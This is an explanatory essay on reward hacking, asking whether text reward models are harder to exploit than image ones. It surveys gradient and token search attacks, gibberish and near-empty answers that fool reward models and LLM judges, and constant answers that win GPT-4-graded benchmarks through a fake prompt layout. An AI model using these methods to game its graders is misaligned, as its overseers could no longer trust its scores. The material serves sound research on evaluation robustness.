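# How much discreteness protects text reward models from exploitation

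## What does it mean to exploit a reward model, and why might text be safer than images?

A reward model is a neural network that scores outputs roughly as people would. It takes a question and an answer, or a caption and a picture, and returns a single number. Developers use reward models because human judges are too slow and expensive to grade all the outputs a training run produces. They then train the policy, the network that generates the text or images, to get higher scores. This works as long as a higher score means a better output. Sometimes the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. The policy is then exploiting the reward model, which researchers also call reward hacking.

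Many researchers expect image reward models to be easier to exploit than text ones. Pixels vary almost continuously, so an optimizer can change a picture by amounts too small to see. Text is made of tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary with no intermediate values between them. Whether this protects text reward models, and from what, depends on how the reward model learns its scores and how the policy raises them.

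### From human choices to a score

Training starts with pairs. Annotators see a prompt $x$ and two outputs, prefer one ($y_w$) and reject the other ($y_\ell$). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first output:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_\ell) = \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_\ell)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

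Here $R_\theta$ is the reward model and $\theta$ its parameters. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the resulting loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_\ell)\big)\big]$$

If the two outputs have equal scores, the pair adds $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. If the preferred output leads by 2 points, the predicted probability that it is preferred is 0.88, and the pair adds only 0.13. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the loss. The loss also covers only the outputs that annotators compared, so the network has to extrapolate when it scores an output unlike any of them.

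The policy $\pi_\phi$ usually begins as a copy of a model that can already write or draw, the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective rewards high scores and charges for moving away from that starting point:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

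The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the base model's. Its unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms, and $\beta$ sets the price per nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, recall that this objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

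so the ideal policy is the base model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A small calculation shows how much the base model's probabilities count for. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a meaningless string whose log-probability under the base model is 200 nats below that of a sensible answer. The string becomes as likely as the answer only if it scores 20 points higher. On a scale where a 2-point lead already stands for an 88% preference, that is a very large lead.

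The plainest way to optimize against a reward model involves no training at all. In best-of-n sampling the base model draws $n$ outputs, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. The drift this causes is easy to work out. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than a given output. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is

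$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $n = 1000$ this comes to about 5.9 nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which a number of earlier papers treated as exact, is an upper bound and that the true figure can be far lower. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, whose drift never exceeds $\log 2$ for any $n$, while the formula grows without limit. For long answers, where the same text hardly ever comes up twice, the formula is close to exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to a wider class of generators, including those with continuous outputs, so it is not specific to text.

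A cruder limit also applies to best-of-$n$. Because it picks one of $n$ samples, it can make any type of output at most $n$ times more common than it is in the base model. If the base model produces gibberish once in a billion answers, best-of-1000 returns gibberish at most once in a million, whatever score the reward model gives it.

### What counts as an exploit

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true objective minus the reward model's score, $\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$. It describes reward hacking as optimization moving probability towards outputs that maximize $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. Early in training, $r^*$ and $\tilde r$ usually rise together. Strong optimization then moves the policy into parts of the output space that the reward model's training data hardly covered, where superficial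 signs of quality can dominate the score.

Nobody can observe $r^*$ directly, so experimenters compare the reward model with a better judge, called a gold measure, which may be a panel of people, a stronger model or a known correct answer. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful when it produces two answers to the same prompt that the reward model and the gold measure rank in opposite orders. Two similar answers can meet that test by luck, so in experiments with a simulated gold measure the researchers also require the reward model to score the bad answer above its average for ordinary answers, and the gold measure to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below its own average.

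Different kinds of output can pass such tests. A nonsense exploit is a high-scoring output that any reader recognizes as meaningless, such as a string of unrelated word pieces. A readable exploit is fluent or plausible but worse than its score implies, such as an answer that is padded to look thorough or that flatters the user. Image exploits vary in a similar way. *Reward-Instruct* (2025) reports that generators tuned with reward models can produce pictures with artifacts and repeated objects in the background, but a picture with those faults still has a recognizable subject.

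### Two ways of using a reward model

An optimizer can use a reward model to score a finished output, or it can differentiate the score to learn which change to the output would raise it fastest. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods in its field by which of these they use.

Reward-gradient methods differentiate through the reward model, and in image generation the whole chain can be differentiable. A typical image generator starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes how backpropagation starts with the gradient of the reward at the finished image and carries it back through these steps. At each step it produces a "gradient image", an array in the same format as the noisy picture at that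 point. It then carries these gradient images into the generator's weights, where the contributions of all the steps add up. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture with three color channels, the gradient at the output holds 786,432 numbers, one for each value in the picture.

Reward-query methods see only the score. Best-of-n is one of them. Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, is another, and rests on the identity

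$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y|x)\big]$$

The gradient on the right is that of the policy's own log-probabilities. The reward is only a number that multiplies this gradient, so training makes high-scoring outputs more likely without using any information about why they scored well. Policy-gradient training therefore uses no gradient from the reward model, which makes its estimates noisier. Han, Hu and Liu (2026) point out in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* that gradients passed back through continuous outputs have much lower variance than estimates of this kind. Tejaswi and colleagues list slow convergence and a need for many samples among the drawbacks of methods that rely on scores alone.

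Researchers have used both policy gradients and reward gradients to train image generators and language models. But reward gradients have a longer record in image generation than in text, where policy gradients dominate. Unless a study uses the same optimizer for both, comparing text with images therefore also tends to mean comparing optimizers.

### Why a pixel moves and a token does not

Take a picture $x$ and the gradient $g = \nabla_x R(x)$. Moving the picture a short distance $\rho$ along the gradient gives

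$$x' = x + \rho\, \frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad R(x') \approx R(x) + \rho\,\|g\|$$

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, reverse the sign of the same step to find how far a tiny change can lower a picture's score. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how making some pixels slightly darker and others slightly lighter, in a pattern people don't notice, can completely change a network's output.

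The step has a large effect because it changes so many pixel values at once. Suppose that changing one of the 786,432 values by a single brightness level, 1/255 of its range, moves the score by four millionths of a point on average. Changing every value in the direction that raises the score then adds about 3.1 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that 96% of people would prefer the new picture to the old one, though they could hardly tell the two apart.

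Real image reward models seem to have such steep slopes. Kim and Sim fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 against one reward model, HPSv2, and tracked sharpness, meaning how far a worst-case nudge could lower the score. As sharpness grew, the scores of two other reward models fell, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. That fits with the generator climbing spurious slopes, though PickScore and ImageReward are only stand-ins for human preference.

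A language model represents each token by an embedding, a vector of real numbers, and a reward model can be differentiated with respect to those numbers just as it can with respect to pixels. For example, a vocabulary of three words might have two-dimensional embeddings, with "good" at (0, 0), "great" at (3, 0) and "grape" at (2, 2). The current word is "good", and the reward gradient points in the direction (0.8, 0.6). A step of length 0.5 leads to (0.4, 0.3), where there is no word. The nearest word is still "good", so rounding undoes the step. A step of length 2.5 leads to (2, 1.5), which rounds to "grape". But the gradient describes the slope around "good", so it is a poor guide to the score of a word that far away, and "grape" may score much worse.

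In real models, token embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary are isolated points in that space. An attacker therefore can't follow the gradient smoothly from one token to another, but can still use it to guide a search. The greedy coordinate gradient algorithm, for example, uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps and then tests them one by one.

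Another option is to feed the reward model a blend of word embeddings. If a language model gives "good" and "great" a probability of one half each, their average embedding is (1.5, 0), and small changes in the probabilities move it smoothly. Tejaswi and colleagues define the distance from such a blend to the closest real token as the vocabulary error, which is 1.5 in this example. The reward model was trained only on real tokens, so the further a blend is from all of them, the less reliable the model's score and gradient are. The alternative is to score a real token and apply the resulting gradient as if the input had been the blend. This removes the vocabulary error, but the gradient is no longer computed at the point where it is applied.

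The same obstacle appears in research outside reward modeling. *TIGER* (2026) deals with privacy attacks that reconstruct training data from the gradients a participant in shared training sends out. An attacker can optimize an image input directly, but with text must turn the optimized embeddings back into valid tokens, and the search space grows with the vocabulary and the length of the text.

Pixels are also discrete, taking integer values from 0 to 255 (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021, *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*). This hardly hinders an attacker, because the levels are ordered and neighboring levels look alike, so rounding to the nearest one barely weakens the attack. Token numbers have no such order. In text, the wide and irregular spacing of the permitted points hinders the optimizer more than discreteness itself does.

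### The case for the contrast

Wang, Wang and Yang call the discreteness of text the most obvious difference between studying robustness in language and in vision. Simple gradient attacks do not carry over into meaningful attacks on text. Imperceptible changes, which are typical of attacks on image classifiers, are hardly possible either, because even the smallest edit visibly replaces a whole token. A person inspecting the input is therefore more likely to notice an exploit in text than a faint pattern across an image.

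Text also stops the reward's gradient from reaching the policy, and a single discrete step is enough to do this. Han and colleagues use a language model that works on continuous embeddings until its last step, when it chooses tokens, and the gradient can't pass through that step. So they train another network, a critic, to predict the reward from the embeddings before the tokens are chosen, and differentiate the critic instead. The policy then follows an estimate of the reward's gradient, whereas an image generator with a differentiable reward model can use the gradient itself.

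Images also give exploits more room than text does. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, with 8 bits for each of its 786,432 values, holds about 6.3 million bits. An answer of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds about 4,700, less than a thousandth as much. An exploit can use any bit that affects the reward model's score but that people ignore, and images have far more of these. Text's advantage is only relative, because 4,700 bits still allow for some $10^{1410}$ different answers, and annotators will have compared a vanishingly small fraction of them.

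The last reason text might be safer is that a language model gives very low probability to nonsense, and a reward-query method can reinforce only what the policy produces. A meaningless string with a high score has no effect on training if the policy never emits it. The KL penalty adds to this protection, as the 20-point example showed. Image generators also give nonsense low probability, and the KL penalty and the best-of-n bound apply to them in the same form. Unlike a score, though, a reward gradient can point towards an output that the generator has never produced.

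Researchers have claimed, mostly in passing, that text is harder to attack than images. Bukharin and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology, write that adversarial attacks can measure the robustness of image and speech models, but that the discreteness of language makes such attacks on text reward models challenging and robustness itself harder to define. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023), which studies attacks on chatbots that accept pictures, reports the intuition that images are easier to attack because they are continuous and high-dimensional, and warns that better discrete search may narrow the gap. Neither paper concludes from the difficulty of attacking text that a text reward model has no weaknesses.

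### Three claims and three answers

"Discreteness protects text reward models" can stand for any of these claims:

1. Exploits do not exist. No text gets a high score and deserves a low one.
2. Exploits exist, but no practical optimizer can find them.
3. Optimizers can find exploits, but at a higher cost than in images.

The claim that exploits do not exist and the claim that they cannot be found require different evidence. A single meaningless text with a high score refutes the first claim, at least for the reward model that gave the score, however the text was found. Whether an exploit can be found depends on the optimizer and its budget. An attacker who can place any token anywhere may easily find a text that a policy cannot reach, because the policy has to assign a string reasonable probability before it can learn anything from the string's score.

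The difficulty of exploiting a reward model has to be measured in some unit. For an attacker, this might be the number of outputs scored or the computing time used. For a policy, it might be the KL divergence from the base model, in nats, at which the gold measure starts to fall. Each claim may also hold for nonsense exploits but fail for readable ones. For example, a padded answer uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, so a policy can write one while staying close to the base model.

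The overall gap between text and images might be a difference in kind. If so, discreteness would prevent a form of exploitation that continuous outputs allow, and a text reward model should hold up even against an optimizer as strong as those that defeat image reward models. Image generators that build pictures from a fixed vocabulary of image codes should also gain some of this protection.

Text and images might instead differ only in degree. Both would then contain the same general sort of exploit, but those in text would be harder to find. We would need to measure how much harder, and the gap should shrink as methods for searching over tokens improve.

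The gap might instead come from method, because researchers usually optimize text and images with different tools and judge the results by different standards. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a hypothesis from earlier work on images that methods with direct access to reward gradients are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning is. If that explains the gap, it should narrow when image generators learn from scores alone, and text should lose its apparent safety when an optimizer can use the reward's gradient. Different standards of evaluation could also create a gap if, for example, experimenters counted a faint texture in a picture as an exploit but treated a padded paragraph as a matter of style.

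## Do reward models give high scores to meaningless text?

The claim that exploits do not exist is the easiest of the three to test. For answers one token long, the test needs no optimizer, because a reward model's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and a computer can score all of them.

### Every possible one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The tokens included words and word fragments in many languages, pieces of program code, emoji, blank space, and control tokens that mark such things as the end of a text. Nine of the models came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was its best model with 2 billion parameters. All ten started out as language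 models from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama family.

The highest-scoring tokens were meaningful words. Eight models gave their highest score to "LOVE" or "Love", one to "LIFE" and one to "freedom". The smallest model, GRM-Gemma2-2B, gave "LOVE" 4.56 points, about seven standard deviations above its average of −5.28 for the tokens that the Gemma and Llama vocabularies share. "Felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, scored nearly as high. In a related model based on Llama, most of the lowest-scoring tokens were broken code.

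One of the ten models, GRM-Llama3-8B, is an exception. It gave some of its highest scores to answers with no relevant meaning, even when answers were limited to one token. It too ranked "LOVE" first, but it ranked the control token that marks the end of a text second, ahead of "LIFE" and "happiness". A reader would see that answer as blank. Its top twenty also included three fragments of code, one of them the name of a Java error. When the researchers added each token's score as the "best" thing ever to its score as the "worst", this model ranked "Belgium" fifth and "Denise" fourteenth.

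The other nine may have done well partly because a reward model usually starts as a language model, which already gives higher probability to words that could answer a question. Christian and colleagues found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and in half the models this held even after they allowed for how positive each word was. This bias works against junk, which is rare in ordinary text. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), repeated the search with 54 variants of the question. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens of the Gemma-based models, on average five were words of affection and fellowship and none were words of personal achievement. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The underlying language models' word probabilities showed the same pattern before any training on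 preferences.

Sensible words can still get scores they do not deserve. The 2025 paper also compared the reward models' rankings with votes from about 12,500 people on a website that asked which of two things they ranked higher. Most models ranked something like "Unconditional love" or "Imagination" highest among more than 7,000 items, but GRM-Llama3-8B ranked "Sports bra" highest. The average rank correlation with the human votes was only 0.29, though the voters were not a representative sample and saw pictures as well as words. Some models also gave very low scores to neutral words for minority groups, probably because such words often appear in rejected answers in the training data. A policy would learn to avoid those words, which would make its output worse but would not give it a way to exploit the reward model.

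The search covered every single token, so no optimizer could find a higher-scoring one-token answer than the one at the top of the list. This is evidence that discreteness protects reward models, but it is limited. The question asked for one word, so a sensible word was a proper answer, and a single token leaves little room for the odd combinations that an exploit might need. Exhaustive search also quickly becomes impractical for longer answers. With 256,000 tokens, there are 66 billion two-token answers and $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ three-token answers. At 10,000 answers a second, scoring the two-token answers would take 76 days and the three-token ones about 53,000 years.

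### Greedy coordinate gradient

Searching for longer answers requires trying only promising candidates. The greedy coordinate gradient algorithm was first used to attack chatbots. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that the algorithm looks for a string of tokens that, when added to a prompt, makes a chatbot start its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement. An attacker can use the same algorithm to look for text that a reward model scores highly.

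The algorithm represents the token at position $i$ by a one-hot vector $e_i$, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding $v_i$, so the score can be differentiated with respect to $e_i$ as well. The result is one number for every token $w$ in the vocabulary:

$$g_{i,w} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial e_{i,w}} = E_w \cdot \nabla_{v_i} R$$

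Here $E_w$ is the embedding of $w$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ should then change the score by about $g_{i,b} - g_{i,a}$. This is only an estimate, and a poor one for distant tokens, so the algorithm uses the gradient to choose candidates but not to judge them. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes the same loop for prompts. For a reward model it runs as follows:

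1. Start with any string of the desired length.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Make $B$ candidate strings, each with one swap drawn at random from the shortlists.
5. Run the reward model on every candidate to get its true score.
6. Keep the candidate with the highest score and go back to step 2.

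A 20-token answer drawn from a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 5.1 million single-token swaps. With $k = 256$ and $B = 512$, the algorithm shortlists 5,120 of them and scores at most 512.

For a toy example, add "grim" at (−2, −1) to the earlier vocabulary of "good" at (0, 0), "great" at (3, 0) and "grape" at (2, 2). The starting answer is "good good", with a score of 0. Suppose the gradient is (0.8, 0.6) at the first position and (0.2, 0.3) at the second. Putting "grape" first should then add 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 points. "Grim" has a negative estimate at both positions, so a shortlist of two words per position leaves four candidates. The true scores here are invented:

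| Candidate | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| grape good | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| great good | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| good grape | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| good great | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The candidate with the best estimate has the lowest actual score, and the algorithm keeps "great good". If "grape" in second place is still worth 1.0 in the next round, the answer becomes "great grape", which scores 3.4 and makes no sense. The search can also get stuck because it changes one token at a time and some improvements need two changes at once. Failing to find high-scoring nonsense therefore doesn't prove that there is none.

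### What the search found in longer answers

Christian and colleagues adapted the algorithm to GRM-Gemma2-2B, with some changes to keep short searches from looping. For the one-word question, the best three-token answer was "LIFE" with bold-type marks before it and a period after it. It scored 9.45, more than twice as much as any single token. "LOVE" between bold-type marks scored 9.05, 4.5 points more than "LOVE" alone. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means that 99% of people would prefer the version with the marks, which is hard to believe when only the formatting differs.

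The researchers then dropped the words "in one word" and searched for longer answers about the best thing ever. Starting from a row of x's, the search reached a score of 9.68 with a jumble of phrases about an ultimate answer, authentic love and the beauty of imperfections, ending in a friendly greeting. Starting from the sensible answer that the matter is subjective, it reached 9.34 with a garbled version of the same idea. One of the highest-scoring answers about the worst thing ever described itself as a famous response that wins. Searching for the lowest scores instead produced strings of code fragments, with scores down to −16.97.

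These answers are ungrammatical but not meaningless, since a reader can tell what they are about. The reward model still gave very low scores to meaningless code. The experiment covers only one small model, and the paper does not report scores for well-written answers to the same questions, so it does not show that the ungrammatical answers would beat them. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a larger model at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard: random tokens scored −3.42 on average and answers by GPT-5 scored 17.48, but gibberish found by reinforcement learning scored 43.78. The claim that exploits do not exist is therefore false for text, although nearly all meaningless strings score badly.

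### Near-empty answers

Developers also use language models as judges. The judge reads a question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, then replies yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. It need not be trained on human preferences, so it is not strictly a reward model, but a policy can exploit it in the same way.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe coming across such an exploit when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, its KL divergence had risen sharply, and it was producing only stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct. The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers (a blank space, three punctuation marks and six such phrases in four languages) on twelve judges, using three sets of mathematics questions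 and two of general reasoning questions. The table shows how often eight of the judges wrongly accepted these answers, first averaged over all answers and question sets, then for the combination of answer and question set with the highest rate.

| Judge | Average error rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
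| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Repaired 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

General-Verifier was fine-tuned for this kind of grading, but it accepted a blank space as the answer to 66.8% of the questions in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Larger models are not always harder to fool. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters graded well and had low error rates, while those with 32 and 72 billion did worse on near-empty answers.

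The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes that judges make these errors mainly because they solve the question themselves instead of grading the answer, and that larger models do this more. Zhao and colleagues offer their own explanation only as a preliminary hypothesis, but one of their experiments is consistent with the survey's. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reference and the answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic. On one of the general-reasoning sets, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a vote over five verdicts helped the 72-billion-parameter model somewhat, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average error rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

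Near-empty answers, unlike gibberish, are ordinary text. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for more of them by having each judge continue a solution and keeping the short continuations that changed its verdict from "no" to "yes". These strings had a perplexity of 1 to 100, or an average log-probability of at least −4.6 nats per token. Strings from gradient-based attacks had perplexities of a million or more, or an average of −13.8 nats per token or lower. Low probability under the base model may keep a policy from producing the gradient-based strings during training, but it hardly protects against the *AdvJudge-Zero* strings.

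It is less clear how far this applies to reward models that return a number. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers, reports that in up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns fooled judges that write out their verdicts, while judges that only classify an answer were robust. It also notes that process reward models, which score individual steps, reward surface form over logic. However, Li and colleagues tested strings found using a small judge on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores from 1 to 5. The strings scored 4 or higher 80.9% of the time, compared with 37.7% for ordinary bad answers.

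### Constant answers that win benchmarks

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed that text without content can also get high scores from GPT-4. They entered "null models", which return the same text whatever the question, in three chatbot benchmarks graded by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 questions, their null model won 86.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, while the best verified chatbot at the time had 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

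The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so that GPT-4 treated the real question and answers as finished and compared two empty answers to a fake question. This layout alone had a win rate of 76.8%. A prefix found by random search over tokens, which needed only GPT-4's verdicts and no gradient, added the rest. Constant answers that argued for their own quality won less than 1% of the time, and an optimized string without the fake layout also failed against GPT-4. The layout alone had almost no effect on judges based on Llama 3, but with an optimized prefix it won about 95% of the time. The GPT-4 result therefore reflects how the benchmark presented answers to the judge more than which text the judge prefers. The Llama result is closer to a search for tokens that a reward model scores highly. Rewording the judge's instructions did not stop the attack on Llama, and a filter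 for improbable text did not detect the version without a prefix.

### Have later judges been fixed?

Some reward models have given high scores to meaningless text. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 model-written solutions that had been cut to their first sentence and labeled wrong. The judges then accepted almost none of the ten near-empty test answers, which were not in the training data, and the smaller judge agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

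The repair worked less well on new strings. When Li and colleagues tried their larger collection on the repaired judge, at least one string fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Many newer judges had no such repair. At least one of the original ten answers fooled Qwen3-30B on 79% to 98% of questions, and a single everyday interjection fooled it on 85% of MATH questions. These rates apply when the string replaces the whole answer. When the strings were added to the end of a wrong solution, they fooled the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time. Results also vary with the test. Omni-Judge, another specialized grader, accepted a blank answer to 49% of MATH questions in the test by Zhao and colleagues, but Li and colleagues fooled it with the same ten answers on only 0.01%.

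*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the most recent audit, tested seven open judges with 14 kinds of degenerate answer on 471 mathematics problems and found large differences between the judges. A small specialized judge, xVerify, accepted none of these answers on more than 0.4% of the problems, and Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, had essentially one weakness. A judge fine-tuned for verification accepted two of them on more than 60% of the problems, although it graded ordinary answers more accurately than the model it came from.

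A flawed judge does not always spoil training. Li and colleagues ran training on MATH 10 times with an unrepaired Qwen3-30B as judge, and 5 runs collapsed into false positives. None did after they hardened the judge. Lyu and colleagues could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy produced a string by how often the judge accepted it. The string with the highest product was the first to be exploited in all 12 main runs in which exploitation occurred. To get exploitation, however, they had to plant the strings in the policy's fine-tuning data. Without planting, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and control runs showed no exploitation in 300 training steps.

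## How much harder is it to search over tokens than over continuous inputs?

Searches for undeserved high scores succeed in text, but they may still be harder than searches over images. The comparison is cleaner within one language model, where an attacker can either choose the input tokens or set their embedding vectors directly while the rest of the network stays the same. Attacking a text reward model and an image reward model can't show how much harder it is to search over text, because the two networks differ in far more than their inputs.

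### One network attacked in two ways

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, made this comparison on small language models. The goal was exact control of the output, not a high score. The attacker had to make the model continue a random text with a particular sequence of random tokens, each of them the model's most probable choice. In the continuous attack, Fort added a perturbation of any size to the vectors of the first $a$ tokens and improved it over 300 gradient steps. The target length at which half the attacks succeeded, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number of vectors:

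$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The constant $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens an attacker can control per perturbed input vector. It was 24 for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and about 128 for Pythia-1.4B. In the larger model, letting the attacker change only half of each vector's numbers halved the number of tokens the attacker could control, and so did requiring one perturbation to work on two texts at once. In Pythia-70M, putting 100 random tokens between the perturbed vectors and the target did not weaken the attack.

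Fort attacked Pythia-70M by replacing the first tokens of a 40-token text. The search handled one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the best. The attack needed about 12 input tokens to force one output token, 17 to force two, and 33 to force four. Per position, changing vectors gave the attacker about 200 times as much control as changing tokens.

But a vector also holds far more information. In Pythia-70M it has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 50,304 carries $\log_2 50{,}304 \approx 15.6$ bits. Fort therefore calculated how many input bits the attacker must set to control one output bit:

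$$\chi = \frac{\text{bits per input position}}{\kappa \, \log_2 V}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.

| Pythia-70M | Tokens | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per input position | 15.6 | 8,192 |
| Output tokens controlled per position ($\kappa$) | 0.12 | 24.2 |
| Input bits per output bit ($\chi$) | 8.3 | 21.7 |

Per bit, tokens were 2.6 times as effective as vectors. Fort finds this unsurprising, since the model was trained on real tokens, not arbitrary vectors. This evidence suggests that tokens are less useful to an attacker mainly because each holds so few bits, and that the difference between tokens and vectors is one of degree.

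This is an early result, and the token result covers only one very small model and targets of at most four tokens. Both values of $\chi$ could also be too high. The token search visited each position only once, so a better search might need fewer tokens. The figure for vectors includes all 16 bits of every number, although the least significant bits may not affect the network's output.

The discrete attack also took much more computation. Trying 50,304 tokens at each of 12 positions takes about 604,000 runs of the network to force one output token, whereas the continuous attack forced 24 output tokens with 300 gradient steps. The greedy coordinate gradient algorithm, which tries a few hundred candidates per step, would narrow this gap. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that optimizing vectors and then rounding them to the nearest tokens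 usually fails because the rounding error destroys the attack. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando et al., 2024) found that, in multimodal models that turn images into tokens, continuous optimization of images used a third as much computation as text optimization while covering 50 times as many input tokens.

### Larger models are easier to steer

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) later repeated the continuous half of Fort's experiment on larger models in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They trained a single vector to make an unchanged language model reproduce a given text with at least 99% of its tokens correct. For random dictionary words, one vector controlled 72 tokens in Pythia-410M and 139 in Pythia-1.4B, close to Fort's 70 and 128, and 792 in Llama-3.1-8B.

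A Llama vector has 65,536 bits, and 792 tokens from Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 carry about 13,400 bits, so each output bit took about 5 input bits. The same calculation gives 15 for Pythia-1.4B. These ratios are somewhat too low, because a dictionary word may consist of several tokens and the later ones are partly predictable. If we count only how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text, the ratios are 14 for Llama and 30 for Pythia. By either measure, Llama, the newer model, was two to three times easier to control per input bit.

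The number of input bits does not determine how much an attacker can do with them. Fort's values of $\chi$ ranged from 15 to 25 within the Pythia family, and Microsoft's Phi-1 had 49. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) kept the input the same size and varied the network by cutting Llama-3.1-8B down to its first layers and briefly retraining it. They then measured how much book text one vector could reproduce without error. The vector controlled 97 tokens with one layer, 400 with four, and 1,438 in the full model. Neither study tested token attacks on these models, so the evidence for the 200-fold gap between tokens and vectors still comes from Pythia-70M.

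### How many bits does an exploit need?

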